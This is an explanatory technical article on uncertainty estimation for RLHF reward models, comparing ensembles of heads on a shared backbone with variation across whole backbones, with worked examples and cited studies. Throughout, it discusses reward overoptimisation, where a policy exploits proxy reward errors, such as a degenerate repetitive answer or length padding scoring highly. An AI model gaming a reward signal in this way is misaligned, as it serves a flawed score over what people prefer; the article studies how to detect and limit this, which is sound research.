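# Uncertainty in reward models: varying the last layer or varying the features beneath it

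## Reward models, their parts, and what it means to be uncertain about a score

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a number to a language model's answer, with higher numbers for answers that people would prefer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure that turns a language model trained on raw text into an assistant that follows instructions. Human raters cannot judge every answer the procedure generates, so a reward model scores the answers instead. It learns from a limited set of human comparisons, and its scores for answers unlike any in that set can be badly wrong. An uncertainty estimate measures how far to trust each score.

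Most methods get this measure by producing several versions of a reward model that all fit the comparisons and looking at how much their scores differ. The versions may differ only in the last layer, or also in the large network beneath it. That choice determines which errors the spread of scores can reveal.

### Backbone and head

A reward model usually starts life as a language model, which has two parts. The backbone, a large pretrained transformer network, turns a text into a list of numbers, and a final "unembedding" layer turns those numbers into probabilities for the next word. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the usual conversion: remove the unembedding layer and train the model to output a single score instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a small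 linear layer on top of the backbone as the most common design. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the score for a prompt x and an answer y as a dot product, which in the notation used here is

r(x, y) = w · z(x, y)

The vector z(x, y) holds the features that the backbone computes for this prompt and answer. The vector w is the head, which has one weight per feature. A typical z has hundreds or thousands of entries, so the head has far fewer weights than the backbone, which has millions or billions. Training normally adjusts both the backbone and the head. Some researchers use a small multi-layer network as the head, but it can still use only the information in the features. If no combination of features tracks repetition, for example, no choice of w can penalize an answer for repetition.

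The training data are comparisons. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

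If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training minimises the average of −log P over all pairs, where P is the probability the model gives to the rater's choice. A pair adds a loss of 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 and 2.13 if the other answer does, so confident mistakes dominate the loss. With a linear head, the score difference is w · (z⁺ − z⁻), so the comparisons constrain the head only through differences in features between two answers to the same prompt.

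### Optimising against the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n: draw n answers from the language model (the "policy") and keep the one with the highest score. Larger n means harder selection. Researchers measure how far selection has moved the policy from its starting point with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n the standard formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 for n = 16 and 8.4 for n = 12,500. (Strictly it is an upper bound, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out.)

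Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. It looks for a policy π that maximises

average r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the initial policy and λ sets the price of moving away from it. The penalty guards against exploiting the reward model, but it is a blunt guard. Eisenstein and colleagues object that it does not address the reward model's errors directly, and that a developer wants the policy to move when the gain is trustworthy. An uncertainty estimate could in principle make that distinction answer by answer.

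The danger in both procedures is overoptimisation. A search for high scores finds excellent answers, and it also finds answers that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying for human labels at every step. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and let it label 100,000 pairs of answers. On these labels they trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and later fell. For best-of-n, with d the square root of the KL divergence, the curve

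gold score = d(α − βd)

fitted well, with constants α and β that depend on the proxy's size and data. It peaks at d = α/2β, and by d = α/β the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this form on data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it up to n = 60,000. In their reinforcement learning runs a KL penalty acted much like stopping early: it did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a similar pattern in practice, where the training reward climbs while downstream evaluations peak and decline.

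If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher proxy score would still raise the gold score, though more slowly than the proxy score because it would partly select for noise. Gao and colleagues conclude from the observed decline in the gold score that either the noise breaks these assumptions or some other failure is at work. The troublesome case for an uncertainty method is an error that grows as the policy moves away from the training data.

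*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) includes an extreme case of a proxy reward model overrating a bad answer. The prompt asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community. After long training against the proxy, the policy named no company and produced phrases like "ensure compliance and ensure quality and quality". The proxy scored this answer 7.1, while the gold reward model scored it −0.9.

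A gold reward model is only a substitute for people, and some are better substitutes than others. Gao and colleagues use the gold model to generate the labels, so its scores are correct by definition. Eisenstein and colleagues instead trained a larger evaluator on the same human preference data as the smaller reward models. They warn that its errors may correlate with those of the models being tested, so they added a second evaluator that was not trained on those data.

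### Two kinds of uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish two sources of uncertainty about an outcome. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, such as that of a fair coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. For example, someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but could remove that uncertainty by checking a dictionary.

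Reward models face both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and collecting more labels would not make them agree. The Bradley-Terry model places this randomness in the label, which it treats as a biased coin flip that favors y⁺ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, explains that under this assumption the underlying score has no randomness, and any uncertainty about it is epistemic.

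The variance of a label splits accordingly. Let p be the preference probability that one plausible reward model gives for a pair. Then

total variance = (variance of p across models) + (average of p(1 − p))

where the first term is epistemic and the second aleatoric. If every model gives 50%, the terms are 0 and 0.25. If half of the models give 95% and the other half 5%, the terms are about 0.20 and 0.05. The average prediction is 50% in both cases and the total is the same, yet in the first case the raters are split and in the second the models do not know.

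Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to distrust an unfamiliar answer. Aleatoric uncertainty is high when two answers are about equally good or when raters have different tastes, so penalizing it would steer the policy away from contested subjects without improving safety. It can also be close to zero for a terrible answer. If the proxy gives such an answer a score of 7.1 and an ordinary answer a score of 0, those scores, taken at face value, imply a probability above 99.9% that a rater would prefer the terrible answer, which leaves almost no aleatoric variance. Epistemic uncertainty can still be high, because the training pairs contain little that resembles the terrible answer, and reward models that fit those pairs equally well could score it very differently.

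Some reward models output a variance along with the score. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) classes that variance as aleatoric uncertainty. It contrasts this with Bayesian reward models, which express epistemic uncertainty by putting a probability distribution over the weights. A large predicted variance therefore doesn't show that plausible models disagree about the score.

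Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two sources of epistemic uncertainty. The data may be too few to identify the best function in the class the learner considers, and that class may not contain the right function. When the backbone is fixed, the class contains every linear function of one particular z. Varying w then addresses the first source, while doubt about z belongs to the second. Whether uncertainty counts as epistemic or as irreducible noise also depends on the features. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two overlapping classes of data points that become separable once each point has a second feature. Rater noise that looks irreducible with one set of features may therefore be ignorance that a better set would remove.

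### Combining several scores

An ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores a developer combines into one. Four rules for combining scores recur in the literature. The table applies each rule to invented scores from five models, for an ordinary answer and for an odd answer that only one model overrates.

| Rule | Ordinary answer (0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1) | Odd answer (4.0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6) |
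|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.93 | −0.37 |

Best-of-n would pick the odd answer if it used the mean, and the ordinary one under any of the other rules. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, do not count the mean as a conservative rule, since one faulty member can pull it up. The minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation, is safe as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer. It needs no tuning, but it can be so cautious that it lowers performance. The last rule subtracts k times the standard deviation, and a larger k makes it more cautious. Coste and colleagues subtract a multiple of the variance instead, and Yang and colleagues try both. Doubling the disagreement doubles a standard-deviation penalty but quadruples a variance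 penalty. Methods that yield a mean and a standard deviation from a single network can use the same subtraction. None of these rules would lower the odd answer's score if all five models gave it a 4.0, because there would be no disagreement to penalise.

### The constant that preference data leave free

Scores from separately trained models are not comparable as they stand. Take any reward model r and add to it a number C(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the answer. The score difference for a pair becomes

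(r(x, y⁺) + C(x)) − (r(x, y⁻) + C(x)) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

so every Bradley-Terry probability, and with it the training loss, stays exactly as it was. Nothing in the comparisons fixes C(x), and each training run can settle on its own.

Suppose one model scores two answers 2 and 1, and another scores them 12 and 11. Both give the first answer a 73% probability of being preferred, so they agree on everything that the comparisons could determine. Yet the standard deviation of their scores for each answer is about 7. Taking the minimum always selects the first model's score on this prompt, which reduces the ensemble to a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues call the median and the minimum meaningless under these conditions. The mean is still meaningful because the average offset is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it doesn't change their order.

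A penalty on the standard deviation does not escape. Write model m's score as s(m) + C(m), a meaningful part plus an offset. Across models,

variance of scores = Var(s) + Var(C) + 2 Cov(s, C)

The middle term is the same for every answer to a prompt, but the covariance varies. An answer gets a larger penalty when the models with high offsets happen to rate it well and a smaller one when they rate it badly. This difference is unrelated to how uncertain the answer's quality is.

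The remedy of Eisenstein and colleagues is a small extra term in the loss for each pair:

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

The first part depends only on the difference between the two scores and the second only on their sum. Adding C(x) to both scores changes the sum by 2C(x) but not the difference, so the single best offset is now the one that brings the sum to zero. The scores 2 and 1 become 0.5 and −0.5, and so do 12 and 11. This removes the spurious disagreement but not any real disagreement. If a prompt has several pairs, the best offset makes their scores average zero. On new prompts, the scores are centred only as well as the model generalises the centring.

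*RewardUQ* uses the same term and describes it as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. Shifting every score by the same amount is not a substitute, because C(x) can still vary from prompt to prompt. The InstructGPT developers applied such a shift so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, and Gao and colleagues used one to recentre their scores on the initial policy's average. Reward models that learn from labels on individual answers, such as factual or not factual, do not have this problem of an undetermined C(x).

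### Where the models can differ

Once the offsets are under control, the remaining spread depends on what the developer allowed to vary. There are four main levels, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

- Head. All versions share one backbone and hence identical features z. Only w varies, either across several separately trained heads or through a probability distribution over the weights of one (a Bayesian head).
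- Adapters. The pretrained weight matrices stay frozen, and each version adds its own low-rank change to them. This is LoRA, which replaces a matrix W by W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices with few trainable numbers. The features now differ between versions, within the limits of these small changes.
- Full fine-tuning. Each version starts from the same pretrained checkpoint and trains all of its weights on the preference data with a different random seed.
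- Pretraining. Each version has a backbone from its own pretraining run. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, with seeds that changed both the initial weights and the sample of text, and fine-tuned each of them five times per task.

Descriptions of the third level are easy to misread. Coste and colleagues fine-tuned a full copy of the network for each ensemble member, so the features varied as well as the reward head. But they report that the members differ in the random initialisation of the reward head and the order of the training data, which sounds like variation in the head alone. Their members share the pretrained starting point, whereas members of a true head-only ensemble have the same features for every answer.

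## How much of the uncertainty a fixed backbone hides

Heads on one shared backbone can differ only in how they weight its features. Another backbone might have computed different features for the same answer, and a developer who trains only one can't tell how much the score would have changed. The law of total variance separates the variation among heads on the same backbone from the variation between backbones.

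### Variance within and between backbones

Imagine drawing a backbone at random from those the developer might have trained, and then drawing a head for it from those that fit the preference data. For a fixed prompt and answer, the variance of the score is

Var(r) = average over backbones of Var(r | backbone) + variance over backbones of E(r | backbone)

Here Var(r | backbone) is the variance among heads on one backbone, and E(r | backbone) is their mean score. The formula adds the variance within backbones to the variance between them. A head-only method estimates just the variance within its own backbone.

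The table shows invented scores for one odd answer, with prompt offsets at zero.

| Backbone | Scores from two heads | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.01 |
| B | −0.4, −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.01 |

The average within-backbone variance is 0.01. The two means each lie 1.25 from their midpoint of 0.75, so the between-backbone variance is 1.25², or about 1.56. The total variance is about 1.57, and the full standard deviation is about 1.25. A developer who has only backbone A finds a standard deviation of 0.1 and concludes that the score of 2.0 is reliable.

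Adding heads does not help. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the error of each of J ensemble members as a shared part c plus an individual part u. If these parts are independent, then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/J) · Var(u)

For heads on one backbone, c includes any error that the features force on all of them. If Var(c) is 1.56 and Var(u) is 0.02, going from 2 heads to 100 lowers the variance of the average's error only from 1.57 to 1.56, and the heads' disagreement doesn't reflect c. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can recover c. Adding any function of the answer to its true quality and subtracting the same function from every member's error leaves the scores unchanged, so a high score on which all heads agree is equally consistent with an excellent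 answer and with a shared mistake.

The error that the heads share matters most when their scores are used to choose an answer. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, best-of-n overrates its chosen answer by at most √(2v log n) on average, where v bounds the variance of the average score's error. For n = 16 and v = 1.57, the bound is about 3. A developer who counted only two heads' individual errors would take v to be 0.01 and calculate a bound of 0.24.

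### How heads can agree on a wrong answer

A small example shows how the gap between backbones arises. Let q be an answer's quality and l its length, and suppose the training answers have (q, l) = (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), so that quality and length are always equal. Backbone A computes only q + l, and backbone B computes only q. A head with weight 0.5 on A and a head with weight 1 on B give every training answer the same score, so the two models have the same training loss. They would also do equally well on held-out answers from the same source.

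Now a search for high scores turns up two answers unlike any in training.

| Answer | Feature on A | Score on A (head 0.5) | Feature on B | Score on B (head 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded (q = 0, l = 4) | 4 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good (q = 2, l = 1) | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.0 |

Every positive head on A scores the padded answer higher. The preference data rule out a negative head, because it would get every training pair backwards. Two plausible heads, 0.475 and 0.525, give the padded answer scores of 1.9 and 2.1, so they agree closely even though both are wrong.

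A more flexible head would not fix this. On backbone A, a padded answer with q = 0 and l = 3 has the same feature, 3, as the good answer. Any head therefore gives the two answers the same score, and any set of heads gives them the same spread. Real backbones are unlikely to lose length this completely, but the argument applies to any distinction that z leaves out.

### Underspecification

Backbones A and B illustrate a general problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These predictors can behave very differently on data from other distributions, and the usual test set can't be used to choose between them.

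They distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, in which the best predictor on the training data has to use a misleading feature. One example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Every well-trained model would rely on those marks, so comparing models would not expose the problem. Comparing models can reveal underspecification, because repeated training can produce models that disagree.

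Their simplest case is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the average infectious period. Early case counts determine only that difference, and many combinations of transmission rate and infectious period give the same difference. Two combinations that fit the early data identically can forecast peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. Quality and length in the example above have the same problem because they can't be separated using the training answers.

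D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a network that closely resembles a backbone with a head. Its hidden layer is random and fixed, so training fits only the output weights. For very large networks and datasets, two independent draws of the hidden layer lead to the same test error, but the two fitted functions are nearly as different as that error allows. A small shift in the inputs designed to raise one network's error tripled it but barely affected the other's. The fitting rule returns a single set of output weights for a given hidden layer and dataset, so refitting the output layer on the same data would show no spread. These networks' hidden layers are random, whereas a reward model's backbone is trained on a great deal of text, so the tripling is weak evidence of how large the effect is in reward models.

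D'Amour and colleagues used real genetic data from the UK Biobank to build 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure. Many genetic variants are so strongly correlated that researchers keep only one from each cluster, and each predictor used a different selection. All 1,000 did about equally well on British test subjects, but their accuracy varied far more on subjects from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135. The choice of features largely determined how well a predictor transferred.

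Reward models show the same pattern. The 25 helpfulness models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained at 3 billion parameters averaged 69.2% accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But their scores diverged on answers produced by optimisation, and more so between models from separate pretraining runs. Eisenstein and colleagues also object that analytically computed ranges of plausible rewards cover the uncertainty from having finitely many preference pairs, but not the uncertainty in the representations that pretraining supplies.

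### Why a larger penalty is no cure

If head-only spread is too small, multiplying it by a constant corrects it for every answer only if it is too small by the same factor each time. That factor can differ between answers, as two more invented answers show.

| Answer | Head-only standard deviation | Between-backbone standard deviation | Full standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
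| Terse | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.36 |

The padded answer is more uncertain, but a head-only penalty is three times as large for the terse answer, or nine times as large if it uses the variance. Multiplying the penalty by a constant doesn't change these ratios. A factor of 12.5 would raise the padded answer's penalty to the correct 1.25, but it would also raise the terse answer's penalty to 3.75, when it should be 0.36. If the two answers have equal mean scores, best-of-n picks the padded one however large the multiplier.

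For some purposes, only the order of the uncertainties matters. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, make this point about outlier detection, where a standard performance measure depends only on how a method ranks the test points. A penalty on reward depends on both the order and the size of the estimates. The order determines which answers are penalized more, and the size determines how much extra score an answer needs to offset its uncertainty.

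In the length example, a very large multiplier makes matters worse. Let the heads on backbone A have a mean weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.025. Subtracting k standard deviations then gives

penalised score = (q + l) · (0.5 − 0.025k)

Below k = 20, the padded answer still scores higher than the good one. At k = 20, every answer scores zero. Above 20, the scores change sign, so the reward model ranks all answers in reverse, including the training answers it used to rank correctly. The good answer then scores higher than the padded one, but an answer with zero quality and zero length scores higher than both.

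### How a variance estimate enters the reward

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for the penalty where earlier work had mostly tuned it by hand. They treat an answer's score as a random variable with distribution p. An imaginary adversary may replace p with another distribution Q that has a lower average, but pays λ · KL(Q ‖ p) for moving away from p. The worst case the adversary can achieve is

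effective reward = −λ log E[e^(−r/λ)]

where the expectation is over p. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², this becomes

effective reward = μ − σ²/(2λ)

λ is the weight on the KL divergence penalty in the reinforcement learning objective. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same value for the adversary, though they say the two need not match. The usual rules for combining scores are then special cases. As λ grows, the effective reward approaches the mean, and as λ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the minimum. If the reward is normally distributed, the result is the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues with a multiplier of 1/(2λ). Pessimism is a choice here, because Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian average over the uncertain reward, μ + σ²/(2λ), in which uncertainty raises the reward.

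The four scores from the start of this section show the effect of leaving the backbone out of p. With λ = 1, the two heads on A give the odd answer an effective reward of 1.995, just below their mean of 2.0. Using all four scores lowers the effective reward to 0.11. The optimal policy for the reinforcement learning problem multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/λ), then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. Before rescaling, the odd answer's probability is multiplied by 7.4 using A's heads alone and by 1.1 using both backbones.

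The normal approximation can also be too pessimistic when backbones disagree, because scores that cluster by backbone fit a normal curve poorly. At λ = 0.1 it gives an effective reward of −7.1 for the four scores, although the lowest of them is −0.6. The exact formula gives −0.47. Hahami and colleagues warn of this excess pessimism at small λ.

Hahami and colleagues stress that the effective reward is only as informative as the distribution behind it. They suggest getting that distribution from an ensemble of networks or a Bayesian head, and find the Bayesian head especially interesting because its distribution is normal, which makes the short formula exact. But the formula is exact only for the distribution it is given, so if the variance comes from the head alone, the result still leaves out the variance between backbones. They also suggest that a hand-tuned multiplier may compensate for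 poorly calibrated variances. This can correct an error that is the same for all answers, but it cannot change which answers have the higher variances when that order is wrong.

Small ensembles also add sampling error. With K members drawn from a normal distribution, the relative error of the estimated variance is about √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five members and 20% for fifty-one. However, adding heads to one backbone makes only the estimate of within-backbone variance more precise, and reducing the error in the between-backbone variance requires more backbones.

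### What the spread across training runs estimates

Training several whole networks samples some of the variation that a fixed backbone hides, but the resulting spread differs from a Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over weights that follows from a prior and the data. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) make this difference precise in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*. The posterior is the one distribution that minimises the average loss plus a KL penalty for moving away from the prior. Without the penalty, any mixture of solutions that tie for the lowest loss is optimal, so the loss alone does not determine how much weight each solution should get. In an ordinary ensemble, the random starting points and the optimiser determine how often each solution appears.

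*Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) makes the same point: finding several solutions does not guarantee sampling them from the right distribution. According to *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of ensembles for climate forecasting, even an infinitely large ensemble would not converge to the true posterior. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that ensembles nonetheless approximate Bayesian averaging well, sometimes better than methods with a more obviously Bayesian design, because their members reach several separate solutions. These positions are compatible because an ensemble can cover more of the plausible models than a Gaussian around one of them and still get their probabilities wrong. So a standard deviation of 1.25 across training runs shows that the runs disagree, but it does not justify a statement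 such as "the true score lies within 2.5 with 95% probability".

Seeds also leave out the luck of the data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, apply the law of total variance with datasets in place of backbones:

variance of predictions = average over datasets of the variance across seeds + variance over datasets of the seed-averaged prediction

An ensemble that trains every member on the same data estimates only the variance across seeds. To check how much this misses, Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on 20 fresh datasets, with 10 seeds each, in a synthetic problem where they knew the true curve. A ten-member ensemble underestimated the variance across all these networks. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was also low in a region where its members all missed the curve in the same way. The researchers recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds.

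Jain and Bates measured how much the data part adds by retraining networks on randomly reweighted versions of the training set and comparing the resulting uncertainty with the uncertainty from seeds. The data part was 11% as large as the seed part on CIFAR-10 (small photographs), 30% on ImageNet (a larger image set), 37% on news articles and 66% on skin lesions. Seeds therefore account for most of the uncertainty in all four tasks, which helps explain why ensembles work as well as they do. But their theory assumes that the model class contains the truth, so it leaves out the systematic errors that worry Jiménez and colleagues.

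The skin-lesion task comes closest to a reward model with a fixed backbone, because Jain and Bates trained only a small network on top of features from a frozen pretrained network. The data part was relatively largest in this task, though that may be because there were only 900 training images. In both the skin-lesion and the news task, every run began from the same pretrained model, so neither the seed part nor the data part includes variation from pretraining.

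### When the head can hold most of the uncertainty

The share of uncertainty that a fixed backbone hides depends on which features it computes. A third backbone, C, computes q and l as separate features. Since the two are equal in the training data, the comparisons determine only the sum of their weights. Three heads that fit equally well give the following scores.

| Weights on (q, l) | Padded answer (0, 4) | Good answer (2, 1) |
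|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 1 |

The standard deviation is 1.6 for the padded answer and 0.4 for the good one, so an uncertainty penalty now falls mainly on the padded answer, as it should. The training data are as ambiguous as before, but on C the ambiguity is in the head's weights, so a head-only method can detect it if the heads it produces differ as much as these do.

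Researchers disagree about how closely C resembles real networks. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* that Bayesian heads underestimate epistemic uncertainty because they ignore the earlier layers. They approximate those layers' contribution and prove that including it never lowers the variance. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists the same limitation.

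The main evidence on the other side comes from Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*. They replaced a trained network with a linear approximation around its weights, then placed uncertainty either on all the weights or on the last layer alone. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify film reviews and measured how well the variance separated correct from incorrect predictions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.842 with all the weights and 0.823 with the last layer, a difference within the noise of five runs, and the last-layer version ran ten times faster. Regression and image tasks gave similar results. Wilson and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty lies in how a network uses its features rather than in the features themselves.

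That conclusion goes further than the comparison supports. Both versions make small changes around one trained network, so neither samples the features that another training run would have learned. Ensembles of separately trained networks do, and they performed best in the image tests that included them. The GPT-2 test also used reviews of the kind the model had trained on, whereas a reward model has to score answers that optimisation has pushed away from its training data.

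The results of Wilson and colleagues are still compatible with the theorem of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues. Earlier layers can raise the variance of every prediction without much changing their ranking by variance, and the GPT-2 measure depends only on that ranking. The method of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues would not help backbone A either. It expresses the earlier layers' contribution in terms of the last-layer features, so two answers with the same z still receive the same variance.

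## Ensembles of heads on one shared backbone

When backbone C computed quality and length as separate features, three heads that fit the training data equally well disagreed most about the padded answer. A developer benefits from that disagreement only if training produces heads that differ. The simplest method, training linear heads on frozen features, produces almost identical heads if training runs long enough.

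### Frozen and jointly trained backbones

When the backbone is frozen, the developer runs each training answer through it once and stores the features z. Each of the K heads starts from its own random weights and trains on the stored feature differences z⁺ − z⁻. The heads can't influence one another because the backbone they share doesn't change. To score a new answer, the developer runs the backbone once, and each head computes its own score from the same z.

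In joint training, the backbone learns along with the heads. Each step runs a pair through the backbone, computes a separate loss for each head, adds the losses and adjusts everything. Let e(k) be the probability that head k gives to the wrong answer. Gradient descent then moves

head k in the direction e(k) · (z⁺ − z⁻)

and pushes the feature difference z⁺ − z⁻ in the direction Σ e(k) · w(k)

When the heads give similar probabilities, the sum of their gradients with respect to the shared features points along the average head. The backbone therefore learns features that suit the average head, and it can fit the comparisons while the individual heads barely change. The heads may keep some differences from their random initialization, but they all share the backbone's errors.

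Each head needs its own loss. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015), which studied image networks that share their lower layers, found that averaging the members' predictions before computing the loss removes the diversity from their gradients. *POETS* (2026), which builds ensembles of policies rather than reward models, also uses separate learning rates for the shared backbone and the members' adapters to keep the members from becoming alike.

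The heads share one z per answer, whether the backbone is frozen or trained jointly with them. So neither design captures the variance between backbones, even though joint training fine-tunes the whole network.

### Why linear heads on frozen features agree

Write Δ for the feature difference z⁺ − z⁻ of a training pair. A linear head with the usual penalty on large weights minimises

L(w) = Σ log(1 + e^(−w·Δ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

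where the sum runs over all pairs. This is regularised logistic regression. Its curvature along any unit direction u is

Σ P(1 − P)(u·Δ)² + λ

which is never less than λ. A loss that curves upwards in every direction has a single lowest point, so all heads that train to the end reach the same weights. The random start and the order of the data change the route but not the destination, and the heads' standard deviation is zero for every answer. *Leveraging Ensemble Diversity for Robust Self-Training* (2023) proves a similar uniqueness result for linear heads on a fixed representation with a squared loss.

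The heads converge faster in some directions than in others. Near the optimum, each step with learning rate ε multiplies the gap between two heads by about 1 − εh along a direction with curvature h. If εh is 0.01, 37% of the gap remains after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. If εh is 0.0001, 90% remains after 1,000 steps. Curvature is lowest in the directions where the training pairs vary least, so the heads stay apart longest there.

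On backbone C, the data determine only the sum of the two weights. Suppose that sum is 1. The penalty on large weights then leads every head to the same arbitrary split, (0.5, 0.5), so every head gives the padded answer a score of 2 and the good answer a score of 1.5.

*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), a remote-sensing study, warns of diversity collapse, in which heads with the same frozen features, labels and loss learn similar functions even when their weights differ.

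In *LoRA-Ensemble*, Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024) tested 16 linear heads on a frozen image network. The heads reached 73.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 79.8% for 16 fully trained networks, and the researchers suspect that the heads converged to similar solutions. The accuracy gap is poor evidence of convergence, because full training also adapted the features to the task. The heads' confidence matched their accuracy about as well as the full ensemble's did, with a calibration error of 0.093 against 0.100.

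### Ways to keep heads apart

Training each head on its own random resample of the training pairs produces K different losses and so K different optima. The spread among the heads then estimates how much a head would change if the developer collected another set of comparisons of the same kind. Resampling doesn't help on backbone C, because every resample still contains only answers whose quality equals their length, so every head still puts equal weights on the two features. For whole image networks, *Why M Heads are Better than One* found random starts more useful than resampled data, but training a linear head fully removes the effect of its random start.

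Stopping training early preserves some of the initial differences between the heads, mostly in directions where the training data vary little, which is where an uncertainty estimate should be large. But the size of the spread then depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the scale of the random initialization, none of which is evidence about the answer.

The loss of a non-linear head, usually a small multi-layer perceptron (MLP), has many minima, so training from different initializations can produce different functions, though they aren't guaranteed to differ much.

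The most common remedy ties each head to its own random start w₀ by replacing the usual penalty with

(λ/2)‖w − w₀‖²

Each linear head still has a single optimum, but now a different one. On backbone C, the data push the weights only along their sum, so the difference D between the quality weight and the length weight stays where it started. With a weak penalty and a sum of 1, the scores are

padded answer: 2 − 2D

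good answer: 1.5 + 0.5D

any answer with equal quality and length: q

The heads agree on answers like those in training and disagree four times as much about the padded answer as about the good one, which is the pattern an uncertainty penalty needs. However, the developer's choice of scale for the starting weights determines the size of the disagreement. The padded answer's score has a standard deviation across heads of 0.03 when each starting weight has a standard deviation of 0.01, and 1.4 when the starting weights are fifty times as large.

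A related method adds a fixed random "prior" network to each trainable head. Training can cancel the prior's output near the data, but that output remains away from the data. For linear heads the two methods are equivalent, because if the total weight is w = g + p, with g trainable and p fixed, penalizing g is the same as penalizing the distance between w and p. Neither method would help on backbone A, because the heads there have only one feature to weight.

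### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network takes an extra input, a random index m, and each value of m selects one plausible version of the function. The variation of the output across values of m represents epistemic uncertainty. In a head ensemble, m selects the head.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* to choose which answers to show to raters. They placed ten MLP heads, each with two hidden layers of 128 units, on frozen features from Google's small Gemini Nano model. A penalty pulled each head's weights toward their random initial values and weakened as data accumulated. They also tuned a scale that controls how much the heads differ for the best performance.

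For each prompt, Gemini Nano generated 100 candidate answers, and the system used double Thompson sampling to choose two of them to compare. It picked a head at random and took the answer that head scored highest, then kept picking heads at random until one scored a different answer highest. If 30 tries produced no different answer, the system chose the second answer at random. Another reward model, based on the larger Gemini Pro, judged which of the two was better, in place of raters.

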